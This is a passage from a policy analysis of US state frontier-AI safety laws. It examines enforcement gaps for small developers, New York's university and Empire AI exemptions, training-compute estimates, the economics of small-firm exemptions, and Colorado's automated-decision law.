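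California's unfair competition law may be the most useful of these. It bans unlawful business practices, and the attorney general can seek injunctions and civil penalties under it. The attorney general would argue that failing to report an incident is unlawful under SB 53 and therefore also violates the unfair competition law. The start-up would reply that the legislature chose to penalise only large developers and that a general law should not undo that choice. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, because SB 53 preserves existing remedies and its rule that only the attorney general can recover a penalty covers just the penalty "described in this section". This is an inference from the wording, and a court could disagree.

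Private plaintiffs would have a harder time, because California's unfair competition law lets them sue only if they have lost money or property. Someone hurt in the warehouse might have lost wages, but would struggle to show that the missing report, rather than the accident, caused the loss. Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53, unlike the other two acts, does not expressly rule out private suits. A plaintiff could argue that the act implies a right to sue over a missing report. But California courts look for clear signs that the legislature intended such a right, and there are few here.

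New York's attorney general can sue businesses over repeated or persistent illegality, but the start-up could argue that one missed report is neither. Consumer-protection laws against deceptive business practices are better suited to what the start-up told its customers than to its failure to report to the state. They might apply in any of the three states if a warehouse renewed its contract because the start-up blamed a sensor for the accident, although the start-up could object that a warehouse business is not a consumer. None of these laws depends on the $500 million test, but none was written to make AI companies report accidents.

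### Whether the gap was deliberate

The legislature meant to treat small developers more lightly. In SB 53's findings, it warns against burdening smaller companies, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the shorter transparency report among the recent amendments in its analysis for the September 2025 floor vote. It is less clear that anyone decided to give small developers duties without fines. One of the thirteen changes in the analysis raised the revenue threshold that determines who can be fined, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not mention that small developers would have duties without fines.

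The drafting history may explain the missing fine. The July version did not cover developers below the revenue threshold, so it needed no fine for them. When the September amendments gave them light duties, the drafters may have left the penalty clause limited to large developers. Another California Legislature (2025) analysis of those amendments describes incident reporting as a duty of "large" developers, although the text applies it to all. Legislators who relied on that summary would not have noticed the gap.

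Interest groups did not raise the point in the letters that the committee reprinted. Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill neglected small developers of powerful models, but they did not ask for those developers to be fined, and in the same letter they called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener about the late amendments, mainly those on whistleblowers, he said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

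The later acts are stronger evidence that legislators accepted the result. New York and Illinois both changed the penalty clause to raise the fines for repeat violations, and Illinois added its audit, but both kept the word "large". Lawyers' summaries don't explain the gap either. Wilson Sonsini's comparison covers the amounts and who can sue, but doesn't mention that small developers have duties without fines. Legislators probably tolerated the gap as a consequence of sparing small firms, and possibly intended it, but none of these documents gives a reason for it.

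Deleting "large" from each clause would extend the fines to small developers. But a start-up that had voluntarily adopted a framework might then face a fine for departing from it, which would be a reason not to adopt one. California's yearly review covers only the act's definitions, so it is not designed for such a change, but the agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend any change to their acts.

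## The exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act exempts universities more fully than it does start-ups. Small frontier developers still have light duties, but section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from all of the act's requirements to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026).

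The exemption does not change a university's ordinary liability for harm. A college with $90 million in revenue would have been too small to face the main fines anyway, so the exemption affects deterrence mainly at rich private universities.

### The wording of section 1426

The exemption covers only "accredited" colleges and universities, but the act names no accrediting body. The word usually means approval by a recognised agency, such as the Middle States Commission on Higher Education, which accredits many of New York's universities. The exemption leaves out research organisations that are not colleges. The Flatiron Institute, a research centre in Manhattan, helped to found Empire AI alongside Cornell, Columbia, New York University and others, according to CNYBJ's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium*. If the institute trained a frontier model on its own, this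 clause would not exempt it.

The words "in New York state" are new to the exemption. The 2025 version of the act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) exempted accredited colleges and universities wherever they were. The new words most naturally describe where the institution is, so NYU could argue that the exemption covers research at its Abu Dhabi campus. A Boston university with a small teaching site in Manhattan would have a harder time arguing that it is exempt.

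The exemption applies only "to the extent" that a university is doing academic research, so one institution can be exempt for one project and covered for another. Morrison Foerster describes universities "engaged in academic research" as exempt, which a reader could mistake for a blanket exemption. Suppose Cornell trains a frontier model for a study and a year later sells hospitals access to it. The act would apply to the sales, because selling access is not academic research. Cornell would then have to issue a transparency report, because the definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who "has trained" such a model. It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights alongside a paper counts as research. The university has the better argument, because academics routinely publish their work, but publication also lets strangers start misusing the model.

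The act does not define "academic research." The 2025 text used only those two words, and the 2026 text added "regarding artificial intelligence models." The longer phrase plainly covers computer scientists who study how models learn or fail. It fits less well if a medical school trains a model to search for cancer drugs, since the research is about cancer. The school would argue that building the model is itself research on a model. A court would probably accept that argument for training the model, but less readily for using it in a clinic.

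The phrase best fits work that needs no exemption. A laboratory that only tests other people's models is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a model. One example is the new state centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the regulator review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The state's new AI office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, could settle some of these doubts by making rules. Meanwhile, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to record in a memorandum which exceptions apply to them, and a university planning a very large training run would have good reason to do the same.

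### A company that buys a university's model

The exemption dates from the bill's first printed version. The New York Assembly version excluded universities from the definition of a "large developer" and repeated the exclusion in a separate duty for anyone setting out to train a frontier model. The definition still included the exemption when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

The same definition had a clause on transfers. If someone transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. A university could therefore train a model under the exemption and sell it outright, and the buyer would have to write the safety protocol. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* presents the clause as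 a limit on the exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the exemption as covering only research "not subsequently assigned to another party". That is slightly wrong, because a transfer gave the buyer duties without ending the university's exemption.

The clause was also easy to avoid, because a university could keep the right to use the model in its own teaching. It would then not have given up all its rights, so the buyer would not have become the large developer.

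The 2026 act has no transfer clause. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model or initiated its training, so a company that only buys a finished model does not qualify. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue could buy a university's frontier model, offer it to millions of New Yorkers, and owe no framework, transparency report or incident notice. California's definition has nearly the same wording, so the same would probably be true there.

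This gap is narrower than it first appears:

- A company that is already a large frontier developer because of its other models must have a framework that applies to its "frontier models". That most naturally includes one it has bought, so Google would gain little by buying a model instead of training it.
- Selling a model for commercial use counts as deploying it and is hard to call academic research. The university would probably owe a transparency report at the time of the sale.
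- A company that planned and paid for the training from the start may have initiated it.
- A buyer that puts more than 10^26 operations of its own into further training is a frontier developer. If it uses less, the dispute about fine-tuning arises again.

The remaining case is a company that has never trained a frontier model and buys one after the research is finished. The drafters knew that models change hands, because the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to renew its statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But only large frontier developers have to file that statement, so the renewal requirement does not apply to a buyer outside that definition.

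The transfer clause may have been dropped by accident. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's exact wording, and legislators then negotiated some additions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). California's act has neither a university exemption nor a transfer clause, so someone must have chosen to carry the exemption over from the original bill. The transfer clause, which had been next to it, was not carried over.

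### Empire AI's broader exemption

Hochul launched Empire AI in April 2024 to give New York researchers computing power that few universities could buy alone. The state put in $275 million. By December 2025, Empire AI had ten member institutions, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025).

Section 1426 takes the terms "consortium" and "institute" from the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024). The consortium is a not-for-profit corporation, and the institute is the state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo that the consortium runs. The RAISE Act exempts both whether or not they are doing research, so it would not apply even if the consortium's own staff trained a frontier model and sold access to it. The main restraint would be the institute's founding statute, which sets its purpose as promoting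 responsible research and public-interest uses of AI.

The legislature gave no reason for this broader exemption. It may have wanted to prevent an argument that whoever runs the computers has "trained" every model that researchers build on them. The exemption does not cover the computers' users. Under *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II*, reports on the project must include the number of small businesses with access to its computers. If one of those businesses trained a frontier model there, it would be a frontier developer like any other. Columbia's researchers would have to rely on the exemption for universities.

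### Public universities and rich private ones

Public universities may be exempt from the act even without section 1426. Only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and New York's list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", where "other" implies that the rest of the list is nongovernmental too. The State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York are public bodies, so they are probably not persons under the act. If so, they are exempt even when they sell a product, an exemption section 1426 would not give them. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists state agencies among the exclusions.

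A reasonable counterargument is that the legislature had little need to exempt a state-owned institute at Buffalo if the definition already left out public bodies, and courts avoid readings that make a clause redundant. But legislatures often add exemptions out of caution, and section 1426 would still matter for private universities and for the consortium. The Research Foundation for SUNY, a private non-profit that administers outside grants, is a further complication. If it hired the engineers and paid for the computing, it might be the person who trained the model, and it is neither a government body nor a college.

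Private universities are clearly persons, and the revenue test counts all their revenue. Columbia, Cornell and NYU each take in billions of dollars a year from sources such as tuition, research grants and patient care. Without the exemption, any of them that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer, subject to the full duties and the fines, while a start-up with billions from investors and no sales would be a small one. Revenue is a crude measure of what an AI developer can afford, especially for a university, whose computer science department cannot spend its hospital's income.

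### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 does not expressly exempt universities, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Stanford would be a large frontier developer under the law if it trained a frontier model. The University of California has a stronger argument that the law does not cover it, because it is a public body. SB 53 does not define "person", and California courts are reluctant to apply a statute's general words to government bodies when that would interfere with their sovereign powers.

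California plans to help academics with a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 only provides for a consortium to design the cluster, and only if the legislature funds the work, although Davis Wright Tremaine write that the act "creates" it. The design is due by 1 January 2027, and the cluster would be within the University of California if possible. California's academics have no exemption, while New York's have both an exemption and working machines.

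Illinois's act appears to have no counterpart to section 1426. It shares New York's definition of a "person", so it probably doesn't cover the University of Illinois, which is public, but it would cover private universities such as Northwestern and the University of Chicago.

### Four cases

Suppose that each of these projects produces a general-purpose model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

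Suppose Cornell researchers train a frontier model to study how it learns, and publish its weights with a paper. Cornell would owe nothing under New York's AI safety law, even if someone lost control of the model and people were hurt. But the exemption has no effect in California or Illinois. Because anyone in California could download the weights, Cornell would be a large frontier developer under SB 53. It would have to write a framework there, and Illinois's framework and audit duties would follow. New York's exemption would spare Cornell the most duties if it never released the model, because other states have little power over research that stays in Ithaca.

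If Stanford did the same thing, the New York act would apply because the model's weights would be available to New Yorkers. Stanford is not a university in New York, so it would have all the duties of a large frontier developer, even though its model would be no more dangerous than the New York university's. The 2025 text would have exempted both universities. Now, a joint project between them would leave one partner exempt and the other covered.

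This difference could be a legal weakness, because the US Constitution limits a state's power to favour its own residents in interstate commerce. In 1997 the Supreme Court applied that limit to non-profits when it struck down a Maine property-tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly Maine residents. New York could reply that free academic research is not commerce. The argument is untested here, and a university has little reason to sue until it trains a frontier model.

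Suppose a drug company pays NYU $80 million to train a model and receives a licence to use it. If NYU's researchers choose the questions and can publish the results, the project looks like academic research. If the contract lets the company block publication and specifies the product NYU must deliver, it looks more like contract development, and the exemption probably fails. Either way, the exemption covers only NYU. The company has duties only if it counts as having initiated the training and used the computing power. If it does not, and NYU's work is research, the company could release the model without anyone having to report the training or the release.

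If two Columbia professors start a company and Columbia licenses the model to it, the company has no exemption because it is not a college. It may not be a frontier developer, however, because it did not train the model. It would become one if it trained its own successor model with another 1.5 × 10^26 operations. With $5 million in sales, it would be a small frontier developer unless Columbia controlled it. If Columbia owned 60 percent of the shares, the company would be its affiliate, and Columbia's billions in revenue would make the company a large frontier developer. Universities usually take much smaller stakes in their spin-outs. A majority stake held by SUNY might not have the same effect, because an affiliate must also be a "person" and SUNY may not be one.

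### How far academic training runs are from the threshold

All four cases are hypothetical, because no university is publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. One of the largest academic runs with published specifications is Apertus, an open language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies parameters by tokens and then by six:

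6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That figure is about one-sixteenth of the threshold and about one-seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. It leaves out later fine-tuning, which would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute built with university researchers and the chip company Nvidia, is smaller still. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The acts probably wouldn't cover it at any size, because a model trained only on genetic sequences is hard to describe as having broad training data and general output.

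Cost is the main obstacle to a university training a model with 10^26 operations. On chips that sustain 10^15 operations a second and rent for $3 an hour each, the computing for one model would cost about $83 million, almost a third of what New York put into Empire AI. That figure excludes failed attempts. A university that owned 300 such chips would have to run them continuously for more than ten years.

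Academic training runs will probably get closer to the threshold. If the largest doubled in size every year from Apertus onwards, one would reach it around the end of 2029. If they grew a hundredfold in three years, as the *International AI Safety Report* projected for some models, one would reach it by the middle of 2027. The later date is more plausible because large runs are expensive. In December 2026, the exemption probably relieves no university of any duty and so barely weakens deterrence. It matters mainly for what it would allow later, particularly if a company paid for the computing.

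### The campaigns over academic research

Academic training runs fall short of the threshold, and many academics depend on models that companies train and then release openly. This helps to explain why academics disagreed so sharply about laws that would rarely have applied to them. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing such models and would hurt academic and public-sector research in particular. An exemption for universities would not have answered her objection, which was about the bill's effect on the companies that supply the models. The leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter supporting the bill with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. After vetoing the bill, Newsom chose Li as a leader of the expert group whose findings helped to shape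 SB 53.

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and other technology companies, as well as universities, made a similar argument against the RAISE Act. In June 2025 it wrote to New York's lawmakers that the bill was "unworkable". On 23 November, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill, it began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, used Meta's public advertising records to estimate that the advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people.

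Field's list of university members includes NYU and Cornell, which also helped to found Empire AI and would benefit from both exemptions in section 1426. Her evidence shows that the universities belonged to the group that paid for the advertisements, but not that any of them approved or funded the campaign. She described their part as inadvertent, although the headline of her report called them "part of the push" against the bill. None of the universities commented to her. She also listed partnerships between some of them and Anthropic or OpenAI, but neither company is among the Alliance members she named, so those ties do little to explain the campaign.

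The Alliance's web page gave two conflicting reasons for calling the university exemption inadequate. The first was that the exemption "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose". This is logically right, since a model is no safer because a university trained it, but it is an argument for covering universities, and the Alliance was asking for less regulation. The second was that the exemption did nothing for companies, which had produced most of the advances behind New York's AI applications, often in collaboration with academics. The Alliance warned that corporate laboratories might move their research out of the state or stop working with New York's universities.

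Cameron Miller, who teaches management at Syracuse University, made a version of the second argument in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. He thought the wording too ambiguous to protect academic-industry partnerships, including Empire AI. His main example was a possible cancer therapy that Google DeepMind had identified with Yale. Google DeepMind's duties come from the frontier models it trains itself, so a partnership with Yale or Syracuse would not change them. His concern is more reasonable when a company pays for a university's own training run, because the exemption does not cover the company.

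The bill's sponsors answered critics mainly by discussing small firms. When a co-founder of Anthropic raised concerns about smaller companies, State Senator Andrew Gounardes said the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to them, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The bill did not cover most universities either, because their models are far too small. The Alliance's page also overstated the bill's reach when it said that the duties began at $5 million in computing costs. That was only the minimum for distilled models, and a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total before it had any duties.

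The 2026 rewrite removed much of what the Alliance had complained about. It kept the university exemption but limited it to institutions in New York, so the Alliance's point about the safety of academic models still applies.

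## The case for sparing small firms: compliance costs and experimentation

Defenders of the exemptions begin with the fixed costs of compliance. A developer with full duties needs a written framework, a system for reporting incidents, and lawyers to check what it publishes, however much it sells. These costs take a larger share of a small firm's income, so some small firms stay out of the market and incumbents face fewer rivals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the first revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025, giving its reason as "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

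A hypothetical fixed compliance cost of $2 million a year would take up 10 percent of a start-up's $20 million revenue, but 0.02 percent of a larger company's $10 billion. If the two charge the same prices, the start-up has to cover the difference from its research budget or raise it from investors.

A fine of a given size also hurts a small firm more than a large one. Eden argued in *New York's RAISE Act*, a law-firm critique from January 2026, that an early fine could put off the investors a start-up needs for its next round. This argument is stronger than his claim that a $1 million penalty could be an existential threat to a company with $50 million in funding, because losing 2 percent of its funding would hurt a company but rarely close it.

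The second argument is that small firms experiment, often trying methods and products that a large company would not bother with. Most of these attempts fail, but little money is lost. A safety law modelled on the habits of a few big laboratories could make every firm work as they do. Eden worried that such a law would deter innovation where experimentation matters most. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) warned that keeping records of safety tests might push smaller start-ups and research organisations out of the market.

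Both warnings concerned New York's act before its 2026 rewrite, and both overstated its reach. Eden's example was a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation. That spending was far below the 2025 text's $100 million floor, so the start-up had no duties under the act, and it would have none under the revenue test either. Complicated coverage rules can still cost small firms money, since a founder who read the alert might have paid a lawyer to find out that the law did not apply.

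### What compliance might cost

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what a frontier AI framework or safety audit costs. The closest figures come from other laws. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company selling "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up the quality-management system that the EU's AI Act requires, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Such AI products are much simpler than a frontier model, but the EU's requirements are more prescriptive than a framework whose content the developer chooses.

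Early estimates of compliance costs can also be badly wrong. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that this would cost about $91,000 a year per company. Two years later, Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, almost fifty times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the SEC left out the outside auditor's fees and the surveyed companies were large.

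State regulators have not done much better on AI. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost businesses. The Chamber lobbies for business, but it is right that a state can hardly choose a sensible deadline or exemption without one.

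The cost of the frontier duties could therefore be well above or below $2 million a year. Training cost is a better measure than revenue of whether a small frontier developer can afford them. At the chip prices assumed earlier for a university, a run at the compute threshold costs about $83 million, and $2 million a year for compliance is 2.4 percent of that. The start-up whose compliance costs equaled a tenth of its revenue has investors who paid for the training run and could also pay for a safety framework.

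The Anthropic proposal behind the committee's $100 million figure suggested covering companies with revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California adopted only the revenue test. The spending test would have spared a modest start-up but covered one that had raised billions and had no sales.

Defenders of the exemptions have a stronger case on staff time than on money. If a laboratory of 60 people puts four of them on compliance, it diverts 7 percent of its workforce, and those four may be the safety researchers it can least spare. Large developers in New York and Illinois also have to share the cost of the regulator. The cost argument should grow stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved twice, a run at the threshold would cost about $21 million, and the same $2 million would be almost a tenth of that.

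### The economics of lighter rules

Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms regulatory tiering. William Brock and David Evans analysed it formally in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). When the cost of compliance per unit of output falls as a firm grows, a single rule for every firm is generally not the best policy.

A stripped-down version of the reasoning needs only one inequality. Let a firm sell *q* dollars' worth of goods a year. A rule prevents harm worth *b* for each dollar of sales, and it costs the firm a fixed amount *F* plus *c* for each dollar of sales. The rule does more good than harm only if

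*bq* > *F* + *cq*, which means *q* > *F* / (*b* − *c*).

If a rule prevents three cents of harm per dollar of a firm's sales, and compliance costs $2 million plus one cent per dollar of sales, the break-even point is $100 million in sales. Below that, compliance costs more than the harm it prevents, so the firm should be exempt even if lawmakers have no wish to favor small businesses.

The law professor Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), applied the same logic to small-business exemptions in American law and included the costs of the exemptions themselves. Lawmakers have to draft them, firms have to work out whether they qualify, officials have to check, and some firms will change their behaviour to qualify. An exemption is worthwhile only if it saves more than these costs. The analysis also applies to enforcement, because inspecting a small firm can take an official nearly as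 long as inspecting a large one and usually prevents less harm.

The inequality depends on harm growing with sales. That is a fair assumption for many rules, since a bakery with ten employees can injure fewer workers than one with a thousand. If harm depends instead on what a firm's model can do, the left side is the same fixed amount for a start-up and a large company, and the break-even point disappears. The main dispute over exemptions from frontier laws is therefore whether small developers are less dangerous, which cost figures cannot settle.

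### Firms that stay below the line

The best-known evidence on behaviour near a threshold comes from France, where many labour rules have applied to firms with at least 50 employees. For instance, a firm that reached 50 had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that more than twice as many manufacturers reported 49 employees as reported 50.

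They estimated the cost of the rules by comparing the actual distribution of firm sizes with the smooth one that an economic model predicts without the rules. The more growth firms give up to stay under 50 employees, the more costly the rules must be. By their estimate, the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, but only 1.3 percent if wages could adjust freely, so the figure depends heavily on the model. Small firms gained from the rules because they were exempt and could hire at lower wages. Workers lost the most.

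Later work by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu suggests that many of the firms at 49 employees were under-reporting their headcount rather than limiting their hiring, which distorts the statistics more than the economy. A size test can cause either problem, and the remedies differ. The legislature should make obligations increase more gradually with size if firms stop growing, and verify headcounts if they misreport.

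Two studies of Section 404 bear more directly on audits. Companies had to comply from 2004 if outside investors held at least $75 million of their shares, known as the public float. Smaller companies received repeated extensions. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below this threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. Because some companies might have lowered their float to avoid complying, he also used their float from two years earlier, which they could no longer change. The companies that had to comply paid nearly twice as much in audit fees. They reported their earnings more cautiously, which was one aim of the law, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

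In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman studied companies below the $75 million exemption threshold. Those with a reason to stay below it invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparison companies. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price.

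Together, these studies support the defenders' premise that an audit can cost a small company more than it is worth to that company's investors. They also show that some exempt companies made themselves less valuable to keep the exemption. But market value leaves out any benefit to people who own no shares. That omission is tolerable when judging accounting rules, which mainly protect investors, but not when judging a frontier safety law, which exists mostly to protect everyone else.

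### Would an AI laboratory hold down its revenue?

A company gains from keeping its sales under $500 million only if the profit it gives up is smaller than the compliance cost it avoids. At a 20 percent profit margin, $10 million in sales yields $2 million in profit. If compliance costs $2 million, only a company that would otherwise have sales between $500 million and $510 million has a reason to hold back. If compliance costs $5 million, the range extends to $525 million.

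Companies that train frontier models tend to grow too fast for a size threshold to hold them back much. A company whose annual sales double every year goes from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days. A French manufacturer with 49 employees that might otherwise add one or two workers a year could stay below the threshold for a decade. The manufacturer's costs above the threshold also rose with its payroll, whereas most of the cost of a safety framework is fixed. The French result is therefore weak evidence about whether a laboratory would restrain its growth.

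Laboratories are more likely to respond through accounting, as the companies that Gao and her colleagues studied did. A laboratory expecting $505 million in revenue for the year could sign a large contract in January instead of December and still count as small for another year. A larger investor could keep its stake just short of control so that the investor's revenue does not count toward the laboratory's total. These manoeuvres are cheap and do little economic damage, but they delay the date when the law's duties apply.

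The compute threshold may be easier to avoid than the revenue test. A wealthy company that has never trained a frontier model, such as a bank planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, could cut the run by 5 percent and avoid every duty in all three acts, and the model would be almost as capable. A start-up has little reason to do this because crossing the compute threshold brings it only the light duties, but a company that already has the revenue would take on the heavier ones too.

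### Phase-ins

The usual remedy for a cliff is to phase in the duties. Legislatures can give a company time after it crosses the threshold, or they can apply the most important duties first and add the rest later. France took the first approach in its 2019 PACTE law, under which a firm generally has to stay above the threshold for five consecutive years before the duties apply.

The frontier laws already include some delay, through the preceding-year revenue rule and Illinois's 90-day grace period before the audit duty begins. The California committee's July 2025 amendments would have delayed audits until 2030, because few qualified auditors existed and the industry needed time to grow. The legislature later dropped the audits, so California never tested the delay.

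Long phase-ins suit slow-growing firms. A laboratory whose revenue doubled every year would grow from $500 million to $16 billion in five years, so a French-style delay would keep its duties light until it was one of the world's larger software companies. Even with a two-year phase-in, a company whose revenue doubled each year from $900 million in 2027 would reach $3.6 billion in 2029 and not owe a framework until January 2030. It might release several generations of models in the meantime.

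Temporary relief also tends to last. The SEC postponed Section 404 for small companies several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit of their controls. Giving a frontier developer a few months to write its first framework seems justified, as does allowing more time for an audit if there are too few auditors. A delay for incident reporting is harder to defend, since reporting costs almost nothing until an incident happens and even small frontier developers must do it from the start.

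### Chilson's objection

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued against the revenue test on economic grounds in his newsletter, Out of Control. He wrote that a law distorts the market when it imposes different costs on companies doing the same thing. Citing the French threshold, he warned that a sudden jump in duties could leave fewer challengers that grow large enough to compete with the leaders. He also pointed out that the test counts revenue unrelated to AI. A hospital system building its own frontier model would have the full duties, while a start-up building the same model would have the light ones, which gives the hospital system a reason to buy a model instead.

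Defenders can reply that a uniform rule also distorts the market, because a fixed compliance cost favours the largest firm. Legislators must choose whether to favour incumbents or entrants, and the distortion Chilson describes is small. At $2 million a year, the full duties would cost a hospital system with $2 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, which would hardly affect whether it spent $83 million or more on a training run. Chilson concedes that such companies will almost always license a model anyway. He also accepts a practical case for the exemption, since it may stop the law from shielding incumbents from competition.

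His fear that fewer challengers will emerge has more force in slower-growing markets than in this one, where holding back is profitable only within a narrow range. It would become more serious if legislators added expensive duties to the large tier, as Illinois did with its audit, but not to the small tier, because each addition would widen the gap in compliance costs between them.

Chilson does not want the duties extended to small firms. He believes that SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of any size, and he would presumably fix the unequal treatment by regulating all of them less. But he thinks Senator Wiener included the exemption to build a coalition, and he advises firms to plan for it to shrink or vanish as soon as there are enough votes. Start-ups that write a modest framework early will find it much easier to cross the exemption's threshold.

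### Colorado's 50-employee line

Colorado used a different size test in a different kind of AI law. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those that used them, called deployers, also had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments, which are studies of the harm a system might do.

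Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from some of these requirements. To qualify, according to HR Dive, they also had to refrain from training the AI on their own data and make an impact assessment available to consumers. They still had to tell people when AI was involved in a decision and explain the decision on request.

The economic case for an exemption is better here than for frontier models. A developer that spends $83 million on computing can absorb compliance costs more easily than a landlord with twelve employees, for whom an impact assessment could cost more than the tenant-screening software it covers. Harm also grows roughly with size, because a bank that makes 50,000 loan decisions a year can discriminate against far more people than a credit union that makes 300. Headcount is a poor measure of this, though, because a lender that automates most of its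 work could make those 50,000 decisions with 40 employees.

Business groups attacked the law anyway, and legislators tried to widen the exemption. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's original sponsor, introduced SB 25-318 about a week before the 2025 session ended. The bill would have raised the exemption threshold from 50 employees to 500, then lowered it in steps to 100 by April 2029. The Colorado Sun reported that it would also have exempted technology start-ups under five years old that had raised less than $10 million and had revenue below $5 million. Some duties in the bill would have depended on how many decisions a system made, which is more closely related to the harm than headcount is.

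Neither side was happy. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which lobbies for consumer protection, said that "industry got nearly all of the changes it wanted". Chris Erickson, a Denver venture capitalist, objected that the relief would shrink over time and leave fairly small companies subject to the full duties. His complaint shows that phase-ins are politically weak because those who benefit know when the benefit will end. The bill died within days.

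During a special session that August, Representative Ron Weinberg proposed a broader exemption. *House Bill 25B-1009* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) would have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees *or* less than $5 million in revenue. Because either test was enough, a lender with 200 employees and $1 billion in revenue would have been exempt. The legislature instead postponed the whole law from February to June 2026.

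In April 2026, xAI sued to block the act, and the state agreed not to enforce it while legislators worked on a replacement. Legislators adopted a working group's framework largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had convened the group. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

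Colorado's new law has no small-business exemption, after two years of attempts to widen the old one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a deployer as any person doing business in the state who deploys a covered system. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out the missing exemption before the signing, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) confirms that the final law has none. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that the law has no size test for non-profits either.

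The change makes sense because the new act also drops the costly duties that had justified an exemption, namely risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It now mostly requires firms to post a public notice, explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, and keep records for three years. A small firm can manage these duties, although responding to individual requests will take staff time.

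The most demanding duty that remains, human review of an adverse decision, applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules that Colorado adopted on 19 November list factors including the cost of the review, the possible harm to the consumer and whether the company has qualified staff. A company that refuses a review has to support its decision with specific evidence. The standard has no size threshold, so a firm gains nothing by having 49 employees instead of 50. However, a small landlord cannot know in advance whether the attorney general will accept its reasons for refusing a review.

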